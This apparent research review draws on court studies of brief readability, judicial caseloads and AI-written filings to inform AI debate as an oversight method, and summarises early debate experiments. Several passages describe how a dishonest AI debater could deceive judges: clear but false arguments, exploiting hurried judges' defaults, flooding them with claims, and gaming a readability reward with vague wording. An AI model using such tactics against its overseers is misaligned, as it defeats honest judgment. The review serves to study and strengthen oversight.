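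The link could also arise because better lawyers both write more clearly and choose better arguments, even if clear writing doesn't itself help them win. Spencer and Feldman doubt this, because neither experience nor firm size predicted success in their sample, and experience was almost uncorrelated with readability. But these are poor measures of skill, since a lawyer can appear in hundreds of cases and still be mediocre. Corley and Feldman found that elite lawyers wrote better briefs by BriefCatch's standards, as one would expect if skill explains part of the link.

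The strength of the case is even harder to rule out. Lawyers find it easier to write clearly when the facts and the law are on their side, and Spencer and Feldman acknowledge that their results neither confirm nor refute this explanation. Studies of content find larger differences than most studies of style. Spencer and Feldman cite Scott Moss's 2013 review of 102 briefs by plaintiffs in employment cases, which judged quality by factors such as whether the lawyer had cited favorable law. Plaintiffs with low-quality briefs lost at summary judgment 88% of the time, compared with 44% for those with high-quality briefs. Tippett and colleagues (2022), in *Does Lawyering Matter?*, used machine learning to predict summary judgment results from the briefs' text, style and citations, and citations were the best predictor. But stronger cases could explain both results.

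### Experiments with different versions of a brief

An experiment can avoid these problems by changing only the writing and not the case. Several researchers have given judges writing samples in different styles. Sean Flammer (2010) found that judges rated a passage in plain English as more persuasive than one in legalese. Robert Benson and Joan Kessler (1987) found a similar preference among appellate judges and their clerks. Kenneth Chestek (2010) reported that judges, clerks and lawyers were more persuaded by briefs that told a strong story.

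These experiments are better evidence about the writing than the studies of real cases are, but they measure opinions about writing samples. A judge who calls a passage more persuasive may still decide the case the same way. To fill this gap, Spencer and Feldman propose an experiment in which judges or lawyers would decide the same hypothetical case from briefs in different combinations of high and low readability.

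Language models can now rate features of a brief that the Flesch formula ignores. *BriefMe* (2025) presents a collection of Supreme Court briefs for testing how well AI can help lawyers write them, and uses OpenAI's o3-mini model to rate headings and tables of contents against expert guidelines. A high rating means that the headings follow the experts' advice, not that they persuade judges. Researchers could use similar ratings for the logic and organization of briefs from old cases and compare them with the outcomes, though they would still have to separate the effect of good writing from the strength of the case.

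AI models may also serve as the judge. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) examines how easily legal arguments persuade models acting as legal decision-makers. One test gave some evidence that the models responded to the quality of the legal argument and not just to rhetorical skill. But the effect was significant in fewer than a third of the setups, so a developer can't assume that an AI judge will distinguish a strong argument from a well-written one.

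### What this means for AI debaters

In court, clear writing is an advantage only if the other side writes less clearly. Developers can train both AI debaters to write clearly, so neither would gain much over the other, but the judge might read the debate faster. The court studies don't show whether the judge would also be right more often, because they only measure which side won.

Clarity would plausibly help the honest debater. Exposing a lie often takes a careful explanation, and a judge who can't follow it may side with the liar. Some lies also depend on vague wording and would be easier to spot if the debater had to state them plainly.

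But a false claim can be simple and well written, and readers tend to trust text that is easy to process. Spencer and Feldman describe an experiment in which people more readily believed the saying "woes unite foes" than "woes unite enemies," although the two mean the same thing. In another, small investors reacted more strongly to company disclosures that were easier to read, raising their valuations more after good news and lowering them more after bad news. Clear writing would presumably make a debater's lie more persuasive too.

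Clear writing might even make the judge less careful. Spencer and Feldman draw on a psychological theory that people process easy text quickly and intuitively, but reason more slowly and deliberately when a text is difficult. They didn't test this on judges, but if it holds for them, two polished debaters could leave a judge feeling confident without having checked much.

Feldman quotes Justice Stephen Breyer, who doubted that good writing could rescue a bad legal position: "If you're very clear, you might just be very clearly wrong." That is reassuring when the judge is an expert who can recognize the error, but the judge in an AI debate may have to rely on the opponent to point it out.

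Developers should also avoid using a readability score as the training reward. A debater could raise its Flesch score by splitting sentences and replacing exact technical terms with short, vague words, and both changes could make a flaw harder to find. It would make more sense to test whether the judge has understood the arguments and reward both debaters if it has. For example, the judge could be asked to restate each side's main argument before giving a verdict.

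Debate researchers could run a version of Spencer and Feldman's experiment on questions with known answers. They would write a clear and a dense version of each side's case, with the same content, and give different judges different combinations. If judges are right more often when both sides are clear than when both are dense, clarity helps them find the right answer. If accuracy stays the same but reading takes less time, clear writing is still useful. Pairing a clear dishonest case with a dense honest one would show how much a dishonest debater can gain from style alone.

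## What happens to decisions when judges are short of time?

A busy judge may not have time to read even a short, clear brief. The best evidence on overloaded judges comes from two natural experiments, one in American appeals courts and one in Israeli small claims courts. American appellants won less often when their judges became busier, and Israeli plaintiffs won more often when theirs became less busy. Neither study shows which decisions were correct, but both suggest that hurried judges lean towards leaving things as they are. This matters for AI debate because such a bias does different damage from random mistakes.

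### How much there is to read

*Judicial Attention as a Scarce Resource* (Levy, 2013) reports that each federal appellate judgeship received 73 new appeals in 1950, 137 in 1978, nearly 370 in 2008 and 330 in 2011. Congress raised the number of judgeships from 65 to 167 over the same period, but had added none since 1990. The per-judgeship figures leave out the work of senior judges, who are semi-retired but still hear cases, and don't adjust for the difficulty of each appeal.

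The caseload has fallen since Levy wrote. The twelve regional courts decided 30,290 appeals on the merits in 2011 and 24,318 in fiscal year 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. With 167 judgeships, decisions per judgeship fell from about 181 to about 146.

The two opening briefs in an average appeal from Sisk and Heise's sample total about 19,300 words. Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review of reading research put the average speed for silently reading English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At roughly that speed, the two briefs take about 80 minutes to read, and those in 330 appeals a year would take about 440 hours. But three judges sit on each appeal, so if all three read the briefs, each judge has three times as many to read, which would take about 1,330 hours, or two-thirds of a 2,000-hour working year.

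This estimate is too high because nearly half of the appeals that closed in 2011 ended because of procedural or similar defects, most of them presumably before a judge had to read full briefs. Counting only decisions on the merits gives a better estimate.

| | Appeals per judgeship | Appeals each judge sits on | Hours to read both opening briefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All appeals filed, 2011 | 330 | 990 | 1,330 |
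| Decided on the merits, 2011 | 181 | 544 | 730 |
| Decided on the merits, 2025 | 146 | 437 | 590 |

Even the last row leaves out reply briefs, the trial record, the cases that the lawyers cite and the work of writing opinions. But senior and visiting judges take some of the cases, and Sisk and Heise sampled only civil appeals with lawyers on both sides, so briefs in other appeals may be shorter. Judge Ruggero Aldisert, whom Levy cites, thought an appellate judge could read at most 240 sets of briefs a year, and the 2025 load is still almost twice that.

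### How courts ration attention

Appeals courts save time mainly by skipping oral argument, issuing short unpublished decisions and having staff attorneys do the first reading. In 2011 they decided 75% of appeals on the merits without argument and 85% without a published opinion. In the five courts Levy studied in detail, staff attorneys prepared about half of the decisions on average, from roughly a fifth in the Third Circuit to almost 90% in the Fourth. The same appeals tend to get all three treatments, so a case that gets little attention at the start usually gets little throughout.

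*Statistical Precedent* (Copus, 2020) quotes Judge Kozinski's account of how staff attorneys presented cases to judges in the Ninth Circuit. About 70 staff attorneys handled roughly 40% of the cases the court decided on the merits. They described each case aloud, with a draft decision, to three judges who had not seen the briefs in advance. After a few dozen such cases, Kozinski wrote, a judge feels an almost irresistible "urge to say O.K. to whatever is put in front of you."

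So judges probably read much less than the table suggests. They also don't seem to have gone back to the older procedure when the caseload fell, since oral argument is about as rare now as it was in 2011.

Appeals that get short treatment come mostly from people with little power. They include most appeals by people without a lawyer, who filed almost half of all appeals in 2011, and many immigration, Social Security and criminal sentencing cases. Law professors David Vladeck and Mitu Gulati described the result as "two separate and unequal tracks." Other critics accuse judges of largely giving up on correcting errors.

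Levy defends the judges, on the assumption that Congress won't give them more colleagues or fewer cases. An appeals court has two main jobs, she argues, correcting errors and developing the law, and it should spend its limited attention where that attention does the most for both. Three kinds of appeal need less of it:

- Appeals that raise the same issue again and again, such as whether an immigration agency had enough evidence to disbelieve an asylum seeker. Judges and staff become good at spotting errors in these.
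- Frivolous appeals, such as claims that the federal income tax is unconstitutional. The trial court is very unlikely to have got these wrong.
- Appeals that somebody has already reviewed properly. A Social Security claim passes through an administrative judge, an appeals council and a district court before it arrives.

Courts mostly choose cases this way. The exception is appeals by people without a lawyer, which cover every area of law and usually haven't had an earlier review. Courts put these appeals on the short track because they expect many to be frivolous, so they are treating the lack of a lawyer as a sign of a weak case.

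Levy admits that her defense rests on untested assumptions and proposes an experiment. A court would pick some short-track appeals at random, give them oral argument and full consideration, and see whether it reversed them less often than ordinary argued cases. Comparing them with similar appeals left on the short track would be more informative. If full attention led to more reversals, the difference would show how many appellants lose because judges didn't consider their appeals closely. No court appears to have tried either comparison.

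If a case is misfiled, a staff attorney is supposed to notice and ask for a full hearing. But one senior staff attorney told Levy that judges had scolded staff for sending up cases that didn't seem to deserve it, so the staff had learned to avoid doing so. Nancy Leong reviewed the article for Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend recent scholarship. She worried that if staff and unpublished decisions stand between judges and immigration cases, the judges may never notice broader problems with immigration law.

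### When immigration appeals flooded two courts

Some judges had long suspected that overload changes who wins. Richard Posner wrote in 1996 that busy appeals courts had become more deferential to trial judges, though ten years later he thought they had coped "relatively painlessly." Reversal rates had fallen as caseloads grew, which fits his earlier view, but they would also fall if most of the added appeals were weak and judges examined each case as carefully as before.

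Huang (2011), in *Lightened Scrutiny*, avoided this problem. In 2002 the Justice Department ordered the Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews deportation rulings, to clear a backlog of about 56,000 cases. The Board doubled its output, and many of the people who lost appealed to the federal appeals courts. Most of them had to file in the Second Circuit, which includes New York, or the Ninth. Caseloads in these two courts rose by more than 40%, while the other regional courts were much less affected.

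Huang looked at the outcomes of civil appeals from the trial courts, such as contract, copyright and discrimination cases, rather than the immigration appeals themselves. Nothing about those civil cases had changed, except that the judges now also had thousands of immigration files to deal with. He compared the change in reversal rates in the two flooded courts with the change in nine others, a method called difference-in-differences. The nine courts show roughly what would have happened without the flood, including the effect of any national trend.

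Before the surge, about 10% of civil appeals in the Second Circuit and 13% in the Ninth ended in at least a partial reversal or were sent back to the trial court. Three years into it, both rates were about four percentage points lower than they would otherwise have been, a drop of roughly a third. The percentage-point drop was similar in narrower groups of cases, as these estimates show.

| Civil appeals included | Second Circuit | Ninth Circuit |
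|---|---|---|
| All | −3.8 | −3.9 |
| Lawyers on both sides | −4.8 | −4.5 |
| Lawyers on both sides, federal government not a party | −6.0 | −3.6 |

The last two rows help rule out other explanations. Appeals without lawyers go through a separate process, which the surge might have disrupted, but the drop remains when those appeals are excluded. The government had moved some of its lawyers to immigration work, which might have affected its other cases, but the drop also appears in cases between private parties.

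Huang also gave reasons to doubt three other explanations for the drop in reversals. The civil appeals probably had not become weaker, because immigration cases bypass the trial courts and the number of civil appeals kept declining as gently in the flooded courts as elsewhere. The September 11 attacks would have caused a sudden change followed by a recovery, whereas the drop in reversals grew over time. New judges with different politics are also an unlikely cause, because President Bush was appointing judges to the neighboring Third Circuit at about the same rate, and reversals there stayed level.

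An earlier vacancy crisis in the Second Circuit makes the political explanation even less likely. Between 1996 and 1998, five of the court's thirteen seats became vacant, and the Senate refused to fill them. Reversals dropped, then rebounded once four new judges arrived. Both the departures and the appointments raised the court's share of Democratic appointees, so politics can't easily explain why reversals fell and then rose.

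Only two of the eleven courts were flooded with cases, so the evidence is limited. Huang's calculation sensibly treats each court's results over time as related, but the usual formulas for this tend to understate the uncertainty when there are so few courts and only two are affected. Huang also warns that a caseload increase of this size may not always have the same effect.

He couldn't observe how the courts handled their cases internally, so it isn't clear how the extra cases led to fewer reversals. Judge Aldisert had warned that judges may affirm because a reversal takes "a time-consuming, researched opinion." Judge Patricia Wald wrote that time pressure leads courts to reject too many arguments because a party failed to raise them properly at an earlier stage. This mostly hurts appellants, since they must have objected at the right time. If staff or visiting judges did more of the work,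 that could also have reduced reversals without anyone deciding to be more deferential.

It is also unclear whether the courts made more mistakes. The rulings they no longer reversed may have been errors that a less busy court would have caught. But Huang points out that an appeals court has an advantage over a trial judge partly because it has more time to think. Without that time, deferring may be wiser than overturning a ruling after a quick look, and forcing the court to reverse as often as before could add errors.

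### When Israeli judges had fewer cases

Engel and Weinshall (2020), in *Manna from Heaven for Judges*, studied the opposite change, a drop in judges' caseloads. In 2012 the Israeli courts appointed six senior registrars, officials who can decide smaller civil cases, to try out evening hearings. The registrars went to two of the country's six districts, chosen because their court buildings were in convenient, well-guarded areas. The number of civil cases per judge fell by about 12% in one district and 16% in the other, and stayed roughly constant elsewhere.

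Engel and Weinshall sampled 2,085 small claims from all six districts before and after the change, leaving out those the new registrars decided. Small claims suit this kind of study because the two sides argue without lawyers over modest sums, and the courts in the affected districts assign the cases to judges more or less at random. The judges also thought the program was a test of evening hearings, so they had no reason to work harder to prove that lighter caseloads help.

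The judges spent more effort on each case. They heard witnesses more often, decided more disputes on the merits and wrote longer opinions. Plaintiffs became at least 18% more likely to win in full and recovered at least an additional 13% of what they claimed. They were also more likely to have the other side pay their costs.

An earlier study, *The productivity of judges in the courts of Israel*, found that appointing more judges didn't increase the number of completed cases, because the existing judges each completed fewer. This is compatible with the later finding, since judges who spend longer on each case will finish fewer of them, and a count of finished cases doesn't measure any improvement in the decisions.

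Better-considered decisions are not necessarily more accurate, however. Engel and Weinshall had hoped to use appeals to check accuracy, but the parties appealed only two cases in the sample. Perhaps busy judges had been turning away good claims, or perhaps judges with more time became too generous to plaintiffs. The first seems more likely, because plaintiffs have to prove their claims and those without lawyers often need a judge's patience to do so. But the data can't confirm this.

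*Judging fast or slow* (2023) examines the same caseload cut and reports that it particularly helped women and Arab plaintiffs. Jewish women, for example, became more likely to win, recovered more of their claims and did better on legal costs. The paper attributes this to judges relying less on stereotypes when they have more time, but it also considers other explanations, such as a change in which plaintiffs settle or withdraw. If judges do rely more on stereotypes when hurried, their mistakes harm some groups more than others.

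### The parole study and its critics

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, a much more famous Israeli study published by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso in 2011, seems to show the same thing within a single day. It covers 1,112 rulings by eight judges who led parole boards. Prisoners won about 65% of the time at the start of a session and almost never at its end, and the rate returned to about 65% after the judges took a break to eat. The researchers suggested that tired judges fall back on refusal, which keeps the prisoner where he is. Refusals also took less time and had shorter written rulings.

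That reading holds only if the cases late in a session are as strong as the early ones. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard asked people who worked with the boards how cases were ordered, and learned that a board tried to finish one prison's cases before each break and usually left prisoners without lawyers until last. In the researchers' own data, prisoners without lawyers won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with lawyers. Danziger and his colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they controlled for legal representation.

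Andreas Glöckner raised another objection in 2016. Favorable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will tend to hear likely refusals then. His simulations showed that this alone could produce much of the decline in favorable rulings. Fatigue may still have some effect, but a fall from 65% to nearly zero is too large to attribute to it when the order of cases wasn't random. The caseload studies are better evidence because we know why some judges in them were busier than others.

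### Using past decisions to direct attention

Copus proposes that courts use statistics to find the decisions that most need a second look. A model trained on a court's past cases would estimate how often the court reverses appeals of a given kind, using facts such as the subject, the trial judge and the stage at which the case ended. He calls this estimate "statistical precedent." If a staff attorney recommends affirming an appeal of a kind that the court has reversed 85% of the time, the judge should probably read the briefs.

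A decision that goes strongly against the estimate may be a mistake. If only 10% of possible panels would reverse a case and the actual panel reverses it, Copus gives the decision a 90% "degree of error." An estimate near 50% means that the court's own judges disagree, so the law may need clarifying. Copus wants courts to send only the predictable cases to staff and to circulate unusual decisions among judges outside the panel. Judges would still decide every case.

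He tested the idea on the Ninth Circuit, building a model from civil decisions between 1996 and 2010 and applying it to decisions from 2011 and 2012. Decisions that the model estimated to have a high degree of error were more likely to have drawn a dissent and to be criticized in later opinions.

Copus's method measures error as distance from what the court usually does, so it can miss errors that the court makes routinely. Huang found that the same court reversed less often during the immigration surge, which falls within the years Copus used. A model trained on those years would treat some of the drop as normal and would be less likely to flag a decision that the court should have reversed. Developers who train a model to predict hurried verdicts in AI debates would face the same problem.

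### Random mistakes or a default answer?

Some inconsistency between judges is unrelated to a default. Copus cites an estimate he made with Ryan Hübert that a different panel could have changed the result in at least 40% of the Ninth Circuit's civil cases. Engel and Weinshall cite a 2018 study by Norris, which found that rulings become less consistent when judges have heavy caseloads.

Random mistakes alone can't easily explain what happened in the flooded courts, though. Suppose that a fraction r of appeals deserve reversal, and that judges get a fraction e of all cases wrong, whichever side should win. They will then reverse

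r(1 − e) + (1 − r)e = r + e(1 − 2r)

of the appeals. When r is below one half, this is higher than r, because there are more correct rulings to overturn by mistake than incorrect ones to miss. Hurried judges who made mistakes evenly would therefore have reversed more often, but the flooded courts reversed less often.

Suppose that 10 of 100 appeals deserve reversal, and that judges have too little time in 40 of the 100, including 4 of the 10 that deserve reversal. They decide the other 60 correctly. In the hurried cases, they could decide as if by coin toss or always affirm. The last column applies the same two habits to 100 debates in which each side is equally likely to be right, except that instead of always affirming, a hurried judge always picks the first debater.

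| In the 40 hurried cases, the judge ... | Appeals reversed | Wrong decisions in appeals | Wrong verdicts in debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| tosses a coin | 26 | 20 | 20 |
| picks the default | 6 | 4 | 20 |

In this example, most appellants deserve to lose, so affirming by default produces few mistakes. But every mistake hurts an appellant with a good case. In a debate where each side is equally likely to be right, a default is no more accurate than a coin toss.

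A shared default is also harder to correct than random guessing. If three judges decide each debate by majority vote, and each is hurried in a different, random 40% of debates, wrong verdicts fall from 20 to about 10 per 100 debates when hurried judges guess at random. They fall only to about 18 when hurried judges share a default, because those judges make the same mistakes. Training could make this worse, because a debater that chooses its own answer could learn to give whichever one hurried judges tend to accept.

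A debate has no lower court ruling to defer to, so a judge who is short of time might instead default to a prior belief, the answer that came first or the argument that is easiest to follow. The court studies can't show which, but they do suggest that the side that needs more of the judge's time will be at a disadvantage. In a debate, that could well be an honest debater who has to explain why a plausible claim is false.

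Researchers could test whether judges fall back on a default when short of time. They could use questions with known answers, give some judges much less time than others, and swap which debater goes first. The judges have a default if the extra mistakes made with less time favor the answer presented first, or the one they thought likelier before the debate.

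## What happened when AI-written arguments reached human judges?

Since late 2022, anyone with a chatbot has been able to produce pages of legal argument in minutes, while the number of judges has barely changed. Courts are therefore the closest real example of easily produced AI arguments competing for limited human attention. In the United States, more people now sue without a lawyer, and each of their cases generates more paperwork. Judges in several countries complain about long filings whose point is hard to find. Researchers can't say how much of this is due to AI, and the main studies don't measure whether judges now make more mistakes.

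### More cases and more paperwork

The most detailed American evidence comes from *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026), which uses records of more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share of cases involving people who represented themselves stayed near 11% from 2005 to 2022, then climbed to 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. The annual number of these cases rose from an average of about 23,200 to about 41,500. The number of cases with lawyers hardly changed.

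The growth came almost entirely from plaintiffs. It was concentrated in areas such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure, where the main task is to write a clear account of the facts. There was almost none in patent and securities cases. All but six states had more self-represented cases in 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022, which is roughly what one would expect if a new writing tool had reached the whole country at once.

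Shah and Levy also counted docket entries, the motions, responses, orders and hearings that a court logs in each case. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Entries per case rose by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, which implies that cases per court rose by about 87% (1.87 × 1.38 ≈ 2.58). The increase therefore came more from additional cases than from extra activity within each case. An entry can be a one-line order or a 100-page motion, so these figures don't measure how many words judges had to read.

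Cases with lawyers also had 23% more entries each, perhaps because lawyers use AI too. Shah and Levy warn of an arms race in which both sides file more and take up more of the judge's attention without resolving more disputes.

So far the courts have kept up. Although there were far more self-represented cases than before the pandemic, about the same share ended within 180 days. Among those that did, judges dismissed 63%, compared with 60% before AI, and settlements rose from about 20% to 23%. Judges must have worked longer, read faster or passed more work to staff, but the data don't show which.

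Judges could also be deciding cases differently even if outcomes are stable, because the new cases may be stronger or weaker than the old ones. A study like Huang's could avoid this problem by checking whether ordinary lawsuits with lawyers on both sides now end differently in the districts where self-represented cases rose most.

### How much of it did AI write?

To look for AI more directly, Shah and Levy drew 200 complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, for each year from 2019 to 2026. They ran all 1,600 through Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI-generated text. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The share it flagged rose from 1% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. Because the sample was only 200 complaints a year, the true share for early 2026 could plausibly be from 13% to 24%.

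Shah and Levy call their study descriptive. Everyone gained access to the same chatbots at the same time, so the study has no comparison group without AI. They argue that the rise in self-represented cases is hard to explain if AI played no part, but they don't claim to have shown that AI caused it.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that even this goes too far, because the study ignores the economy and politics. Household debt was growing, and people who fall behind often end up in court without money for a lawyer. In 2025 the federal government also cut back consumer protection and civil rights enforcement, which left more people to bring their own claims. The response adds that self-represented cases rose from 10% to 14% of the docket between 2008 and 2012, after the financial crisis, although Shah and Levy describe that period as stable.

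These are reasonable alternatives, and hardship and AI could both have contributed. Hardship might explain just as well as AI why the growth was concentrated in debt and civil rights cases. It is less clear why hardship would also lead to more docket entries per case, including in cases with lawyers.

The response is less convincing about the detector. It objects that the benchmark Shah and Levy cite for Pangram's accuracy didn't include legal writing, and that such programs often flag human text by mistake. But the study also tested Pangram on legal writing, using the complaints from 2019 to 2022, and the false alarm rate was one in 800. The response also describes all 1,600 complaints as self-represented, whereas Shah and Levy sampled complaints by lawyers too and think lawyers are overrepresented in their sample. If people without lawyers use AI more, the true share of AI-written complaints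 is higher than the study's estimate.

Detectors can still be unreliable in other ways. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same set of 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. The Stanford researchers calibrated their own method on filings with invented citations, which they could be confident involved AI. They found signs of AI in more than a third of the 2026 Santa Clara complaints they examined. The exact share is uncertain, but both studies find a steep rise from almost nothing.

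A parallel study, *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), found nearly the same growth in the share of cases brought by pro se plaintiffs (those without lawyers), from 11.33% before ChatGPT's release to 16.94% after. Among complaints written freely instead of on a court's standard form, those with signs of AI contained more citations, but judges dismissed 61.1% of those cases, compared with 53.6% of the others, and they were no more likely to win.

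This doesn't show that using AI hurts a case. People with weak claims may be more likely to use it, and the flagged complaints came more often from people who appeared to be suing for the first time. But the result contrasts with Corley and Feldman's finding that Supreme Court justices favored the side that cited more precedents. Perhaps a long list of citations was a better sign of a strong case when compiling one took a lawyer hours of research, before chatbots could produce one for any case.

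### What judges complain about

In September 2026, Florida's Fourth District appeals court rejected a request from a lawyer in a divorce case and described her filings as "AI slop." The three judges warned that busy courts "can drown in a flood of filings" and that arguments must be "comprehensible to human readers" (Wilkins, 2026, *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad*). The lawyer told a legal news site that she doesn't use AI to generate court filings.

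The court ordered the lawyer to explain herself within ten days, without using AI. She filed 82 pages, and in October the judges referred her to the Florida Bar for possible discipline. Colliander (2026) reports in *Domstol sågade advokatens "AI-skräp"*, an article for the Swedish news site Realtid, that the September criticism was about length and lack of focus, not invented cases.

One of her arguments shows how an accusation can take far less work to make than to check. She said the trial judge had mocked her by mispronouncing her name, and cited misspellings in a draft transcript. The appeals court found that the draft misspelled her name nine times, but misspelled the names of nine other people 61 times. The rebuttal is short and easy to understand, but someone had to count the misspellings in the transcript to write it.

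Justice Susan Griffin of the British Columbia Court of Appeal called judges "a limited human resource" in October, in a case where a man without a lawyer said he had relied on AI. She said judges cannot give such litigants "an unlimited audience" (Mach, 2026, *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings*). She described filings that were verbose, incomprehensible and full of legal language unconnected to legal principles, and suspected that AI had written at least some of them. She warned that judges won't always have time to explain why an AI-generated argument is baseless. If they stop explaining, it will be harder to notice when they dismiss a good argument by mistake.

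Danish judges have seen the same trend in lawyers' work. Jacob Waage, who heads a district court in Copenhagen's Frederiksberg area, said that a small dispute, such as one over a defective car, should need a summary of three or four pages. He now sees such summaries run to 120 pages, with long accounts of past cases and discussions of EU law and human rights. At 260 words a page, the figure American rulemakers use, 120 pages is about 31,000 words, close to the combined limit for both sides in an ordinary US federal appeal. Reading that would take over two hours, compared with about four minutes for four pages.

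Johann Herzog, a Danish appeals judge also quoted in Colliander's *120 sidor om en trasig bil* (2026), said that a court usually has to consider every legal question the parties raise. A hearing that used to take one day can now take a day and a half. He also thinks long filings can hurt the lawyers' own clients, because the main arguments may get lost among minor ones. Judge Silberman gave a similar warning about American briefs in 2015, before chatbots existed. Neither Danish judge can prove that AI is responsible, though Waage has seen filings in which the sender forgot to delete the chatbot's reply.

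All of this testimony comes from judges who had a reason to complain, and it doesn't show how often they miss something important. Some judges have also seen benefits. Vera Scanlon, a federal magistrate judge in New York, has received "better pleadings" and more informed responses from people without lawyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*. She also recalled a brief that seemed sensible at first but cited cases that didn't exist.

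### How courts have responded

Most of the new measures make someone answer for what they file, and few directly limit its length.

| Response | Does it limit length? | Does it make the filer answerable? |
|---|---|---|
| Danish Supreme Court's page guidance | Yes, but only as advice | No |
| Cost penalties | Indirectly, by making unnecessary text expensive | Yes |
| Filing bans | They block one person's filings but set no page limit | Yes, if a lawyer has to sign |
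| Tenth Circuit's human-review rule | No | Yes, for citations and quotations |

The Danish Supreme Court recommends that lawyers write no more than 10 to 20 pages. The lower courts, where Waage and Herzog work, have no such guidance, though Herzog says judges have discussed introducing some.

In Britain, former lord chancellor Robert Buckland wants judges to make people pay for the unreasonable expense that their AI-written filings cause. He argues that lawyers' fees used to discourage long-winded argument and that AI has removed this restraint (So, 2026, *UK judges urged to apply costs regime to limit AI slop litigation*). He thinks existing rules already allow such penalties. Under his proposal, courts would tell people at the outset that they may use AI but must check its accuracy and remove irrelevant or repetitive material. Such penalties could discourage padding without a fixed length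 limit, but a judge would first have to read enough to decide that the material was unnecessary.

Florida's Fourth District has banned some people from filing on their own. Hill (2026) reports in *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says* that one man had filed more than 70 documents in a trial court since April 2025, so the judges told the clerk to reject his further filings unless a lawyer in good standing signs them. TechSpot reports a harsher order from Minnesota's chief federal trial judge, who said any further filings in one case would be "shredded without any additional notice." A ban saves the most reading, but it also blocks good arguments when the person can't find a lawyer to sign them.

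The 70 documents also show that capping the length of each brief does little if a party can keep filing new documents. Such caps work in federal appeals because each side files only one or two briefs.

The federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit will require lawyers and people representing themselves to certify that a human has verified every citation and quotation. From the start of 2027, the court can respond to violations by striking the document, treating the affected issue as waived or deciding the appeal against the filer, according to Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*. Florida's Supreme Court adopted a similar rule in June, as Claims Journal's *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026) reports.

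Such rules deal with invented sources, which a court can check one by one. They would do little about a 120-page filing in which every citation is real but most are irrelevant. Requiring a signature also doesn't make the signer able to check the work. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which examines similar duties in New York, found no research on whether people without lawyers can judge the quality of legal text that AI writes for them.

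Even lawyers may not understand the arguments they present. In Illinois, federal judge Nancy Rosenstengel became concerned that a lawyer was answering her questions at oral argument by reading AI output aloud. Her opinion includes a footnote with instructions for "any AI agent reading this order," which Reason reproduced in *Judge's Opinion Gives Instructions to "Any AI Agent Reading This Order"* (2026).

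### Why AI debates may go differently

AI-written filings often face no equally able opponent. A judge may have to screen a complaint before the other side has answered it, and answering is expensive even for a strong opponent. One large law firm asked for more than $210,000 for the time it spent dealing with fake citations and other bad-faith litigation by a man without a lawyer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*. In an AI debate, the opponent can be a copy of the same model and can check claims with little effort. It could count the misspelled names and give the judge the totals. But the judge would still have to read the reply, so a debater could waste the judge's time with many small claims that each need an answer.

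Developers also didn't train the chatbots behind these filings against a judge who penalizes padding. Feedback on a chatbot's draft complaint normally comes from the user, who may find a long document reassuring, and doesn't include the outcome of the case. An AI debater in training would receive a verdict after every debate. That should teach it to leave out irrelevant material if judges mark it down, but would teach it to write more if hurried judges find long, confident text impressive.

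The judges' attention is not completely fixed either. Shah and Levy note that federal guidance forbids judges to draft opinions with AI, but judges can use it for other work. Just over 22% of judges in a survey by Northwestern University researchers used AI tools weekly or daily, according to Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026). People who judge AI debates could also use such tools, which would reduce their reading but make them depend on another system's account of the arguments.

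The judges who complained could tell that a discussion of human rights was irrelevant to a dispute about a car, but someone judging a debate on an unfamiliar subject may not know which pages to skip.

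## What have debate experiments shown about argument length and judges' accuracy?

Most debate experiments with human judges use transcripts of about a thousand words or fewer, so judges don't have to decide what to skip. In the main experiments, people who read a debate answered correctly about ten percentage points more often than people who heard from a single adviser. Few researchers have varied length by itself. Their results suggest that a debater gains by writing more than its opponent, whether or not it is right, and that extra rounds mainly help weak judges. Nobody seems to have tested how reading time affects accuracy on the same debate.

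### Debates about a hidden story

The first experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues asked people who knew a text to argue for a right and a wrong answer, then showed both arguments to judges who hadn't read all of it. Each side made one statement in *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions*. In the follow-up, *Two-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions*, each side could also reply to the other. In both experiments the judges did no better with the arguments than without them. Judges in the single-turn study did better when they saw passages that people had picked out of the text.

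A year later, Michael and colleagues got a better result with the same kind of question. Nineteen people took turns as debaters and judges, twelve of them from New York University's debate team. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, roughly 130 words, and up to 250 of those characters could be quotations, which the software highlighted as genuine. A consultant had twice as much space, so that the judge could get the same amount of text per round either way. The judge could ask questions and chose when to stop. The researchers scored each judge by

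score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who stopped at once and called the two answers equally likely would get −1. They ran the same procedure with OpenAI's GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and consultants.

| | Judge's accuracy | Rounds | Characters per round | New quotation per round | Judge's average score |
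|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 84% | 2.7 | 1,319 | 362 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 74% | 4.0 | 1,004 | 402 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 78% | 3.8 | 1,188 | 127 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 80% | 4.2 | 926 | 169 | −1.16 |

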